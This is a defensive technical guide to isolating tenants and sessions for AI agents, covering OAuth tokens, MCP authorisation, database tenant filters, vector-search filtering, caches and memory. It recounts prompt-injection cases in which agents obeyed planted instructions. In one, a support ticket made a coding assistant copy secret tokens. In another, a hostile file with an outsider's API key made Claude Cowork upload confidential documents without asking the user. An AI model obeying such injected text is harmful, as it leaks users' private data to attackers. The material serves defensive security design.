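Revocation ends a session early, for example when the user signs out or an administrator at A removes her. The company deletes every session record under her name, so her next call fails. A search that started just before the deletion could still finish afterwards, so the application should repeat the check before it adds the results to the context. Tickets the agent read earlier remain in the conversation's history, so opening that history should require the same check.

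Some systems skip the session record and rely on a signed token alone. The server can verify the signature without looking anything up, so the check is faster and still works if the session database fails. But the server can't detect that a user has been removed. If the sign-in service issues a ten-minute token at 11:55 and the administrator removes the user at noon, the token works until 12:05. The company has to decide whether those five minutes matter. For private tickets, a lookup on each call seems worth the small delay.

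### What a token proves

The first line of the check verifies a token, and how much this proves depends on the kind of token. Most services use OAuth, a family of standards through which a user can give a program limited access. A plain OAuth token is a *bearer token*, which works for whoever holds it. Three additions limit what a thief can do or give the service more information. A token for the ticket service that used them all might contain:

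```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.vendor.example",
  "sub": "4821",
  "aud": "https://tickets.vendor.example",
  "exp": 1796635200,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the caller's public key" },
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The sign-in service, named in `iss`, signs these fields with its private key. Changing user 4821 to another number makes the signature invalid. The `exp` field gives the expiry time, here 09:20 on 7 December 2026.

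The *audience*, `aud`, names the service the token is for. If a token for the status page leaks, the ticket service rejects it because the audience is wrong. This check also stops a malicious service from reusing the tokens it receives at other services. It doesn't stop someone who steals a token for the ticket service from using it there.

A key-bound token deals with that theft. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a method, published as RFC 9449, that works as follows:

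1. The calling program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The sign-in service puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token, in the field `cnf`.
3. For each request, the program signs a short proof with its private key. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The receiving service checks the proof and compares its key with the fingerprint in the token.

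Someone who copies only the token can't produce a proof. Capturing a whole request yields one valid proof, but it works only for that request's HTTP method and address, and it soon expires. Fett and colleagues say the scheme lets services detect such replays. To do so, a service has to store the numbers it has seen or require a fresh value of its own in each proof. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so it can't show whether someone altered the search text, and HTTPS has to protect that text instead.

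Key binding also fails if malicious code runs where the key is, because the code can use the key to sign its own requests. The support company should therefore keep the key with its proxy, outside any sandbox where the model's programs run.

Neither addition indicates to the ticket service that an agent is involved. *Token exchange*, which RFC 8693 defines, can add this information. The application sends the sign-in service two tokens, the user's and its own, and requests a new one for the ticket service. The new token names the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`. The ticket service can then apply rules to the combination, such as letting the user delete a ticket herself but refusing when the agent acts for her. Its log also records whether the user or the agent made the request.

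The same standard allows *impersonation*, in which the new token names only the user. This is easier to introduce because older services need no changes, but the log then attributes the agent's actions to the user. If one agent hands work to another, the `act` field can hold the whole chain of agents. Only the current agent counts for access decisions, and the earlier names are kept only as a record.

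An exchanged token can have a narrower audience and fewer permissions than the one the user signed in with, so less is at risk if it leaks. It is still a bearer token unless the sign-in service also ties it to a key. The table compares the three additions, each taken alone, when somebody misuses a valid token:

| Misuse | Named audience | Key binding | Named agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a copied token at another service | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
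| A thief uses a copied token at the intended service | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| A thief repeats a captured request with its proof | No effect | Stops it if the service tracks proofs | No effect |
| Malicious code uses the token and key where they are kept | Limits it to one service | No effect | No effect |
| Injected text makes the agent misuse its own token | Limits it to one service | No effect | Allows stricter rules for agents |

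The last row is the usual case for an agent, where the right program makes the call with the right token and key but for the wrong purpose. Checking the token can't detect this, so the company still has to keep the session's scope narrow.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

If the support company connects its tools through MCP, the protocol determines some of these choices. The version of 28 July 2026 was still current on 20 November, according to Zuplo's *MCP glossary* (2026). That version completely changed how MCP handles sessions, so much of the older advice no longer applies.

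Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and sets rules for servers that use it over HTTP. Servers that run as a local program take their credentials from the environment instead. Over HTTP, every request must include a token in its header, and no token may appear in a URL, where it could end up in logs. When a client requests a token, it must name the server the token is for. The server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

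If the ticket search runs as an MCP server, the ban on passing tokens on means it can't forward the user's token to the ticket service behind it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a downstream service might accept a token that nobody had checked, and that its logs could attribute requests to the wrong source. The ticket search needs a separate token for the ticket service, and token exchange is a good way to get one.

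The audience rule depends on the sign-in service, because tokens name their audience only when that service supports it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol's list of standards includes bearer tokens but neither RFC 9449 nor RFC 8693. A company that meets only the minimum is therefore still exposed to a thief who uses a stolen token at the server it was issued for. Short token lifetimes reduce that exposure, and the company can add key binding where its client and server both support it.

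OAuth uses the word "scope" differently, for a label such as `files:read` that permits a kind of action but doesn't specify whose files. A user at A and a user at B can hold tokens with identical OAuth scopes, so the company has to record the tenant separately. When a request needs a permission that the token lacks, the server can name the missing permission, and the client should then ask for a token with both the old and new permissions. This is a reasonable way to add kinds of action, but the company should never let a session add a tenant this way.

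The July version removed sessions from the protocol. Under the previous version, a server could issue a session identifier, which the client returned in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header. Alexander, who proposed the removal, found that the length of a session varied by client. ChatGPT opened a new one for each tool call, most desktop programs opened one when they started, and web clients typically opened one per page load. A server that stored a shopping basket under the session might lose it before the next call or share it among unrelated conversations. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers, 90% had no reference to the session identifier in their application code, and 2.5% stored application data under it.

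A server that needs to keep state between calls now creates a *handle*, such as a basket number, and returns it in a tool's result. The model passes the handle back as an ordinary argument in later calls. Saved conversations therefore keep their handles, and a user can resume work on another device. But the handle is also in the model's context, from which it can spread to logs, copied text and other agents.

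The protocol forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. *Security Best Practices* recommends random handles and suggests storing each one's data under the key `<user_id>:<handle>`, with the user ID taken from the verified token. Alexander compares a handle to the address of a Google document, which many people may see but only authorised users can open. A server without logins can check only the handle, so the handle needs 128 random bits and a limited lifetime.

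Akamai, which sells security services, considers protocol-level session hijacking solved by this change but notes that developers must now build the boundaries between users themselves. Older servers remain in use because Alexander's plan lets them stay on the previous version until their developers replace sessions with handles. The support company still needs the fixed libraries for any such server.

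The support company should put the tenant into the token it requests for each conversation and store handles under user, tenant and handle together. The engineer may have conversations open for both A and B under the same user ID. If handles were stored under the user alone and one from B's conversation got into A's, perhaps in a note she pasted, the server would accept it and return B's data. With the tenant included, the server would refuse B's handle in A's conversation.

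## Limiting each data access to the session's tenant

The session record gives the scope of each conversation, but it protects data only if every tool that reads data applies it. Many services do this with a tenant argument. The caller names a tenant, the server checks that the caller is entitled to it, and the query returns that tenant's rows. This works well for ordinary programs but much less well when a model fills in the argument.

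### When the model names the tenant

Baig and colleagues examined this pattern in the software that their company, Fandaqah, runs for hotels. Each hotel is a tenant, and a manager with a portfolio may be entitled to many of them. A tool with a tenant argument looks like this:

```text
get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)
```

Let $\mathcal{E}(p)$ be the entitlement of principal $p$. The server returns the rows of hotel $t$ if $t \in \mathcal{E}(p)$ and refuses otherwise. When a model supplies $t$, injected text can change it to any hotel in $\mathcal{E}(p)$, and the model can repeat the call for the others. One successful injection can therefore reach

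$$\mathrm{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \mathrm{Rows}(t).$$

The entitlement check works as designed and approves every one of these calls. A tenant argument would do little harm for the user at A, whose entitlement is $\{A\}$. But if the support company's engineers can open forty firms' tickets, a sentence in one ticket could bring all forty firms' data into an engineer's conversation.

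If the company added a detector for injected text that missed only a small share of attempts, some would still get through at high volume. The detector also wouldn't help when nobody has injected anything. For example, a manager may ask for a comparison with another hotel, and the wording alone doesn't show whether the task allows it. In Baig and colleagues' trials, the server granted all 26 attempts to read data from a hotel that was within the entitlement but outside the task.

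Their remedy is to remove the argument:

```text
get_reservations(limit)
```

The server now takes the hotel from the session. The model can still call the tool at the wrong moment, but nothing it writes can change which hotel the call applies to.

Record numbers need the same care because they select a tenant indirectly. A tool called `get_ticket(ticket_id)` has no tenant argument, but ticket 9317 belongs to either tenant A or tenant B. The query has to match both the ticket number and the session's tenant, and the tool has to return "not found" if no ticket matches both. Web developers call the lack of this check an *insecure direct object reference*. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) argues that agents have revived this flaw in a form that is harder for reviewers to spot, because the request is now written in natural language and the search is approximate.

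### The five invariants

Removing the argument is the first of five properties, or *invariants*, in Baig and colleagues' design:

1. No tool has an argument that selects a tenant.
2. The scope comes only from a token with a valid signature. The proxy in front of the tools deletes any identity header that the client added.
3. A layer below the tools adds the tenant filter, so a programmer who writes a new tool can't forget it.
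4. The filter covers every tenant-owned table in a query, including those joined to the main one.
5. One function masks personal data in every result before it leaves the server.

The second invariant depends on a canonical form for tenant numbers, much as the allowlist depends on one for host names. An early version of the parser accepted digits from any script, so the program could have treated two groups as the same hotel even though an administrator saw them written differently in the sign-in service. The corrected parser accepts only the digits 0 to 9, without leading zeros.

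The masking function uses column names to decide what to mask. It hides telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces a date of birth to the year, but it leaves guests' names visible because a receptionist has to know who is arriving. New tools get this protection automatically, but the function would not mask a telephone number that someone typed into a column called "notes".

From these properties Baig and colleagues build a short security argument, in which the attacker may control everything the model does. No argument names a tenant, so the model's calls can't influence the scope. The scope comes from the verified token, so it equals $\mathcal{E}(p)$. Every query carries the filter on every table, so every returned row belongs to a tenant in that set. For any sequence $\sigma$ of tool calls in the principal's session,

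$$\mathrm{Rows}(\sigma) \subseteq \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \mathrm{Rows}(t).$$

This holds under four assumptions, each of which can fail in practice:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| All data passes through the filter and the masking function | A tool opens its own database connection |
| The sign-in service records the right entitlements | An administrator adds a user to the wrong hotel |
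| Nothing changes the scope while a connection is open | Other code overwrites the variable that holds it |
| No connection carries one principal's scope to another | The server reuses a connection without resetting it |

It is an argument about the design, not a machine-checked proof about the code. No software can check the second assumption either, because a correct system will still apply a wrong entitlement.

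### From the entitlement to one tenant

The right-hand side of that formula is the same union as before, so the design keeps a steered agent within the manager's portfolio but not within the hotel she is working on. Baig and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Where a tool must work on a single hotel, their design has the agent choose from a list of entitled hotels and the server check the choice against the entitlement, so the model again makes part of the decision.

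The support company closes this gap with the session record. The engineer's session for A has the scope $\{A\}$, and the tools filter by that value instead of by her entitlement. If $t_s$ is the session's tenant, the guarantee becomes

$$\mathrm{Rows}(\sigma) \subseteq \mathrm{Rows}(t_s), \quad t_s \in \mathcal{E}(p).$$

Text in A's tickets can then no longer make the agent retrieve another firm's data. The restriction also makes tasks that span tenants harder. An engineer who suspects that A and B have the same fault must open two sessions and compare the results herself. If that happens often, the company could write a separate tool that counts reports of a fault across all firms and returns only the total.

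Keeping tenants apart also reduces the risk that the model will mix up their information, even when the user is entitled to see all of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that developers train most language models to talk with a single user, so a model has no reliable way to track which facts in its context belong to whom. The paper cites tests in which models summarizing meetings with several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. An engineer with both firms' tickets in one conversation might ask for a reply to A and send it without noticing that it includes a detail from B.

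### Where to put the filter

A programmer could write the tenant filter into each tool's own queries. With 30 tools and 40 tables, the filter may be needed in as many as 1,200 places. If the programmer forgets one, the tool still runs without an error, and a test with a single tenant still passes.

Baig and colleagues compare two better places, the database engine and a single module in the application. Some engines, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server, offer *row-level security*. An administrator attaches a condition to a table, and the engine adds it to every query on that table. In PostgreSQL, the rule for tickets could be:

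```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY one_tenant ON tickets
  USING (tenant = current_setting('app.tenant'));
```

The application sets `app.tenant` to A before it runs the search. A tool's query for all tickets then returns only A's tickets. On a new connection with no tenant set, the query fails.

Fandaqah uses MySQL, which lacks this feature, so Baig and colleagues instead use *views*, stored queries that behave like tables. Each view contains the filter. The application's account can read the views but not the tables underneath, so a query that names a table directly gets an access error.

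The application module needs no change to the database. It builds every query, adds the tenant filter and can't produce a query without a scope. If a programmer passes it raw SQL, the program stops with a type error. If the scope is empty, the module adds the condition `1 = 0` so that the query matches no rows, because a query with no filter would match every row.

The difference between these places shows when something goes wrong:

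| Mistake | Filter in each tool | One application module | Database engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool omits the filter | Every tenant's rows | The module adds it | The engine adds it |
| Code bypasses the module, using the application's account | Every tenant's rows | Every tenant's rows | An error or no rows |
| Code connects with an account exempt from the rules | Every tenant's rows | Every tenant's rows | Every tenant's rows |

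The last mistake is easy to make because database services often come with a powerful maintenance account. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) describe a case involving the database service Supabase. Row-level security barred support staff from a table of secret tokens, but a developer's coding assistant connected with a service credential that bypassed it. An outsider submitted a support ticket whose text led the assistant to copy the tokens into the ticket's thread, where the outsider could read them. They recommend several layers of defence, including filters on incoming text, monitoring and a credential with only the access the agent needs. In PostgreSQL, such a credential can't belong to a superuser or, normally, to the table's owner, because both are exempt from row-level security.

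SQL Server can lock the session's tenant setting for as long as the connection lasts, but MySQL can't. In the PostgreSQL example, any SQL run on the same connection could change the setting. The support company therefore shouldn't give its agent a tool that runs SQL the model wrote.

Fandaqah runs the application module in production because changes to its main database need formal approval. Baig and colleagues saw the database engine block a direct query, but only on a local copy. A company that can change its database has good reason to use both, because the module catches programmers' mistakes early and the engine also blocks queries from code that never calls the module.

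### Joined tables

A query often combines two tables. To list a hotel's bookings with the guests' names, a tool might run:

```sql
SELECT r.date, c.name
FROM reservations r
LEFT JOIN customer c ON c.id = r.customer_id
WHERE r.hotel_id = 12;
```

The filter covers bookings but not customers. This is a problem at Fandaqah because when a guest of one hotel books at another, the new booking can point to the customer record that the first hotel created.

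Baig and colleagues checked the whole database for such links. About two fifths of the relationships between tables linked one tenant's rows to another's at least once. In the worst relationship, 15.72% of rows crossed tenants, and every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Another relationship from the same table crossed tenants in only 0.0014% of rows, so a spot check of a thousand rows would almost certainly miss them.

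The remedy is to require a matching tenant in the join as well:

```sql
LEFT JOIN customer c
  ON c.id = r.customer_id AND c.hotel_id = r.hotel_id
```

Fandaqah's module adds this condition itself and rejects any table that isn't on its list. An earlier version let programmers write joins as free text, and its log recorded only the main table, so an investigator would have found no trace of the customer data. Row-level security also covers joins if every table has a policy. With either method, the second hotel now sees a returning guest's booking without a name until it has its own record of the guest.

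A row with no tenant is outside every tenant's scope. In one large table at Fandaqah, more than three quarters of the rows had an empty tenant column. Hiding such rows is the safe choice, but an agent that adds up the remaining rows will give a wrong total without warning. The support company can avoid this by making the tenant column mandatory.

### What the filter costs

Filtering by one tenant can be fast because the database can use an *index*, a sorted structure that leads straight to the matching rows. Simple hand-written queries for a single hotel took Baig and colleagues between 7 and 19 milliseconds. A scope with several hotels is harder. A view has to work for every session, so nobody can type the list of hotels into it, and the view has to read the list from a session variable. There are two ways to test whether a row's hotel is on the list:

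```sql
-- applies a function to each row's tenant
WHERE JSON_CONTAINS(@scope, CAST(t.team_id AS JSON))

-- turns the list into a small table and looks up each entry
JOIN JSON_TABLE(@scope, '$[*]' COLUMNS (id INT PATH '$')) s
  ON t.team_id = s.id
```

Both queries return the same rows. With three hotels on the list, the first took 5,781 milliseconds and the second took 101. The index was available to both, but it is sorted by hotel number, not by the result of a function, so the first query had to read the entire index. The second makes one lookup per hotel. About a fifth of the tables had no tenant index, and on those both methods read the whole table.

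The application module can type the list into each query, so it avoids this problem, but it has another. These are its median times, next to those of the views with the faster method:

| Hotels in scope | Application module | Database views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 ms | 186 ms |
| 3 | 444 ms | 383 ms |
| 10 | 1,065 ms | 892 ms |
| 15 | 10,005 ms | Not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 ms | 1,549 ms |

The module's time jumps from about one second to ten as the list grows from 10 to 15 hotels. The module also leaves out rows that users have deleted, but no index covers both the tenant and the deletion date. For longer lists, the database therefore stops using the tenant index and searches by deletion date, which takes about the same time however many hotels are listed. The missing index also accounts for most of the time the module adds for short lists. In a separate measurement with three hotels,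 the module added 387 milliseconds to a plain query, 346 of them from the deletion filter.

Baig and colleagues could not add the index to the read-only copy they were measuring, so they did not confirm this diagnosis. If it is right, the slowness comes mostly from the missing index, not from tenant isolation itself.

Limiting each session to one tenant removes the need for a list, but queries may still be slow. As the first row of the table shows, the database ran the module's query in yet another way for a single hotel and took longer than it did for three. The support company should create an index on tenant and deletion date, then check how the database runs the queries that its tools send.

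### Connections that keep a scope

Opening a database connection takes time, so most applications keep a *pool* of open connections and lend them to sessions. If a connection still carries A's scope when the application lends it to B's session, B's search returns A's tickets, even though the SQL is correct and nothing in the log looks wrong.

Fandaqah avoids this by opening a new connection for every request. Baig and colleagues had called the added delay negligible, but withdrew the claim after measuring it. Connecting and logging in took 512 milliseconds and setting the scope took another 126, for a total of about 638, compared with 30 for a typical query. The connection ran through a VPN with encryption, so the delay would be much shorter for an application next to its database. Baig and colleagues now favour a pool that resets the scope each time it hands out a connection, though they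 haven't built one.

In PostgreSQL, the support company can make the setting expire by itself:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.tenant', 'A', true);
SELECT id, title FROM tickets WHERE title ILIKE '%export error%';
COMMIT;
```

The value `true` limits the setting to the current transaction. If the next request to use the connection doesn't set a tenant, no rows match the policy and the query returns none.

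A connection pool can also deliver a response to the wrong user. In 2023, as tianpan.co recounts, a fault in a library that ChatGPT used to reach its cache left a cancelled request's data in a pooled connection, so the next request on that connection received another user's response. Over nine hours, names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers leaked. A tenant filter can't prevent this, because the mix-up happens after the read. The library has to discard any connection whose last request didn't finish.

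### Filtering a search by meaning

The ticket search described so far matches words. Many agents search by meaning instead, using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system splits documents into chunks, stores an embedding for each one in a vector index and returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This ranking ignores which tenant owns a chunk, so if B described the export error in almost the same words as A, B's ticket might be the best match for A's question.

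Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, state the missing condition. For a user $u$ with a question $q$, the search should return only

$$\{\, d \in D : \mathrm{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \wedge\ P(u, d) = \text{permit} \,\},$$

where $D$ here is the shared collection of documents, $\theta$ is a threshold and $P$ is the access policy. In their system, OGX, each chunk receives its owner's tag when the document enters the index. When a question arrives, the server first checks whether the user may search that index at all, then filters the chunks by tag. Because only permitted chunks reach the prompt, all tenants can share one model. The design assumes that nobody can change a tag afterwards.

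Arceo and Narsing tested the filter on three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal departments), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. In 300 probes per configuration, a user from one department asked for another's documents. Without the filter, 98 to 100% of the probes returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with it none did. They also tried 90 probes with injected instructions. Unfiltered searches leaked in 62% of these when the server ran the agent's loop and in 80% when the client ran it, while filtered searches never leaked.

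Both extremes are unsurprising, because a search with no filter will find the documents someone asks for, and a filter that ignores the wording of the question can't be bypassed by rewording it. The tests mainly confirm that the code follows the design. The filter added about 19 milliseconds per search, 14 of them spent contacting the sign-in server, while the model took several seconds to answer.

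The more useful result concerns when the filter runs. Some vector indexes can only find the closest chunks first and discard other tenants' chunks afterwards. In a large shared index, nearly all the closest chunks may belong to others, so little or nothing remains. Arceo and Narsing measured how many of the five best permitted chunks such a search still found, even when it fetched five times as many candidates as it needed:

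| Chunks in the index | Share of the five best found |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

Nothing leaks, but the agent becomes almost useless. It would tell the user at A that nobody had reported an export error, even though her own ticket was in the index. Tenants who write about quite different subjects would lose fewer results. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. They report that these find all five at every size.

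tianpan.co goes further and recommends a separate partition of the index for each tenant. Filtering afterwards also leaves other tenants' text in the program for a moment, where a logging tool may record it.

The filter also has to run on the server. A client that applied it correctly leaked nothing in the tests, but an altered client could call the unfiltered search. Running the agent's whole loop on the server prevents that. It added about three seconds to each answer in Arceo and Narsing's set-up, which waited for complete answers instead of showing text as it arrived.

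### Caches, files and memory

A *cache* stores earlier results so that the application can answer repeated requests faster. If the cache key is only the search text, users at A and B who both search for "export error" share an entry, and the second user receives the first user's tickets. Row-level security doesn't prevent this because the application never queries the database for the second search. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) traces such leaks to cache keys that omit the tenant or session. Some caches for language models also match questions that are only similar, which makes it more likely that users at different tenants will share an entry.

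The support company can build the cache key from the tenant, the user, the tool and its arguments, though the cache will then answer fewer requests. Pages of the public manual are the same for everyone, so they can stay in a shared cache.

Companies that run models for many customers have a less obvious cache, which lets the server reuse earlier computation when two prompts begin with the same words. Gaire and colleagues summarise research by Wu and others, who showed that one customer could work out another's prompt piece by piece by testing which beginnings were already in the cache. Filtering results doesn't stop this, because the server never returns the other customer's text. Keeping a separate cache for each tenant prevents the leak, but the server then has to repeat some computation.

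Files need their own check because the allowlist entry for the company's storage covers both A's and B's uploads. The file reader should accept a file ID, look up the file's owner in the database, and check that the owner is within the session's scope before opening the stored path. If the tool accepted a path from the model instead, which tenant's files it opened would again depend on what the model wrote.

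The sandbox used to search log files can also carry data over between sessions. Providers often reuse sandboxes to save start-up time, so a file that A's program left in a temporary folder may still be there when B's program runs. The company should start a clean sandbox for each session and delete it afterwards.

Some agents also keep notes for later conversations. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. It learns one scientist's methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a shared set of notes. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarise those notes and reveal unpublished work. The agent saves whatever helps with its tasks without marking what is private.

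Each note therefore needs an owner, which the server should copy from the session when the agent writes the note. The tenant may be too broad an owner. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a shared memory with 164 requests for notes outside the requesting agent's scope. As expected, a key with authority over the whole tenant fetched all 164 by identifier. Search by meaning still returned forbidden notes in 43.9% of cases, and it missed 14% of the notes it should have found. If A's personnel manager and A's engineers use the same support agent, the company should file notes under the user as well as the firm.

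### Asana's exposure in 2025

On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project-planning software, released an MCP server that let AI applications read a customer's projects and tasks. On 4 June it found a bug that, according to its notice to customers, "could have potentially exposed certain information" to MCP users at other organisations. UpGuard (2025), a security company that published parts of the notice, reports that the exposure was limited to the kinds of object each user had permission to see. Asana told customers that the bug did not result from a hack, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it.

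The bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana took the server down, fixed the code and restored the service on 17 June. Its status messages, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the interruption as maintenance on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day Asana notified customers.

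Lyons, who covered the incident for The Register, found no explanation of the coding error in Asana's incident report, so it isn't clear which kind of fault was responsible. The SANS security newsletter *NewsBites* attributes the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access controls, which let users reach other customers' data if it was of a type they had permission to access. If so, the server checked what type of object a user could read but didn't reliably check which customer the object belonged to.

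Asana reset every connection to the server, so customers had to reconnect by hand. It has since released a second version of the server, whose tokens work only with the MCP server, according to its documentation. Asana's *MCP Tools Reference* adds that each token requests access to all available tools. Neither rule separates one customer's data from another's, so that separation still depends on the check behind each tool.

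Asana could not easily complete the clean-up alone. It asked customers to review the data they had received over the previous weeks and delete anything that belonged to someone else, and it offered them logs of their MCP users' activity. The support company would need a log that shows the session's tenant and the owner of every returned record. Fandaqah's log would not be enough because it lists the tables a query touched but not the filter, so when a manager is entitled to see several hotels, a read of the wrong one looks the same as a correct read.

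## Leaks that pass both checks

The support company can now refuse requests to unapproved hosts and withhold other tenants' records. Data can still leak through an approved host, because the destination check doesn't verify who owns the account that receives it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, the office agent that runs its code in a virtual machine, had this weakness when it launched in January 2026.

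### The Cowork upload

Cowork's virtual machine could reach only the domains on an allowlist. One of them was `api.anthropic.com`, which programs use to access Anthropic's models and which Cowork needs in order to work. That domain also accepts file uploads, and the key sent with each upload determines whose account stores the file.

On 14 January 2026, two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could exploit this. A user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file that looked like a guide to analysing them. The file also contained hidden instructions and the key to an outsider's Anthropic account. Cowork followed the instructions and used the key to upload a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers. The outsider could then open the document and ask Claude questions about it.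 Cowork never asked the user for approval. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called the method a "creative workaround" for the list of domains.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but Claude Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in a separate test with a different malicious file. These tests show that data could leave this way, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

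Before Cowork launched, Johann Rehberger had found the weakness in Claude's chat product and reported it to Anthropic, which acknowledged it but didn't fix it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025. When Cowork launched, Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and that ordinary users can't be expected to recognise an injection. By 16 January, Anthropic was preparing an update to the virtual machine, according to Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026).

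Anthropic explained in May 2026 that the proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist. Keeping the user's credentials outside the virtual machine did not stop it, because the hostile file supplied a different credential.

Anthropic fixed this with another proxy, which intercepts traffic to `api.anthropic.com` and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it refuses uploads that use anyone else's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, which could otherwise have created a forwarding route like the one through Microsoft Teams.

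This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request. A check is usually safer outside the environment it restricts, and a program with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

### What an approved host grants

Anthropic now prefers to describe an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving a host also approves every function that the agent can reach through it. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. An entry for a large service can give access to everything that service does, whereas each of Hardy's capabilities gave access to one file.

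Suppose that host $h$ offers a set of functions $F_h$ and serves a set of accounts $A_h$. An entry that names only the host approves every combination of the two:

$$F_h \times A_h.$$

For Anthropic's address, one of those combinations was uploading a file to the outsider's account. Restricting the method or path shrinks $F_h$ and would have been enough if Cowork had never needed to upload files. Anthropic's token check instead reduces $A_h$ to one account and leaves the functions available.

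The same problem affects ordinary cloud software. Praetorian, a security company, tested a customer's system whose proxy blocked general internet access but allowed Google's storage domain, because the system had to write files there. All Google customers' storage shares that domain, so the allowlist entry also let the system reach storage belonging to outsiders.

The support company should therefore list what a host can do before approving it. For example, if the company's documentation site has a search box and publishes a list of recent searches, the agent could make part of a ticket public by searching for it. The site may still look harmless because the agent can only read from it. The company's application also contacts a model provider, much as Cowork does. The company's own code makes that call, so the provider's address doesn't need to be on any tool's list.

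### Three questions about each request

A stricter destination check would ask about the credential and the receiving resource as well as the host:

$$r \text{ leaves only if } \ \mathrm{host}(r) \in D \ \wedge\ \mathrm{credential}(r) \in K \ \wedge\ \mathrm{owner}(\mathrm{resource}(r)) \in O$$

Here $K$ is the set of credentials that the company has issued for the task, and $O$ is the set of organisations that may receive its data. A resource might be a storage area, a mailbox or an online form. The table gives an example for each main combination of answers:

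| Is the host approved? | Is the credential ours? | Is the receiving resource ours? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | No | The web fetcher sends a ticket to a stranger's server |
| Yes | No | No | Cowork uploads a document with an outsider's key |
| Yes | None needed | No | The agent fills in a stranger's public form |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent writes to an outsider's storage area that accepts the company's account |
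| Yes | No | Yes | A former contractor's key still opens the company's storage |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent posts a private ticket on the company's public forum |

The host check blocks only the first of these. The session check doesn't stop the others if the data belongs to the session's own tenant.

A company can check credentials itself because it knows which keys it has issued. It often can't tell who owns the receiving resource, because an account number or storage name doesn't identify the owner. The service provider knows who the owner is, so most controls on ownership need its cooperation.

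### Adding the credential at the proxy

The proxy can attach the company's key after a request leaves the sandbox, as in the earlier ticket service example. For Claude Tag, an agent that people message in Slack, Anthropic keeps the credentials for connected services in a separate store, and its proxy attaches the right one to each request. Each credential has a list of hosts that may receive it, according to Anthropic's guide for administrators, *Give Claude access to your tools*. Administrators can't put Anthropic's own hosts on those lists.

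This protects the company's key from theft, but to prevent an upload like Cowork's, the proxy also has to remove or refuse any key already in the request. If it adds the company's key only when no other is present, a key copied from a hostile file will go through.

Removing one header may not be enough either. Some services accept a token in the URL or body of a request, so the proxy has to check every place a service accepts one. This is manageable for the support company's four hosts, but much harder for a coding agent that uses dozens of services.

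Even a perfect replacement does not prevent the leak in the fourth row of the table. An outsider can set up a storage area that accepts the company's account, and the agent can then write to it with the company's own key.

### Headers that name the permitted accounts

Large services offer another control, originally for companies that wanted to stop employees from using private accounts at work. The company's proxy adds a header listing the permitted organisations to each request, and the service refuses accounts that belong to any other organisation.

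Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* explains that a company can't block private accounts by web address, because an employee's work and private accounts use the same addresses. Instead, the proxy has to decrypt traffic to Google and add the header `X-GoogApps-Allowed-Domains` with the company's domains. Google then blocks sign-ins from other accounts, but it warns that this doesn't necessarily stop anonymous use. The agent may therefore still be able to send data to a stranger's public form.

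According to Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2*, a header added by a company's proxy protects only the sign-in step. This limitation matters more for agents, because an attacker can sign in elsewhere and supply the resulting token, so the agent doesn't need to sign in. The hostile file in the Cowork case similarly came with a usable key.

Microsoft has a further protection, still in preview, that covers copied tokens and anonymous access to forms, shared files and meetings. Companies can enforce it on Windows devices they manage but not through a company proxy, so it probably wouldn't help an agent running in a Linux container.

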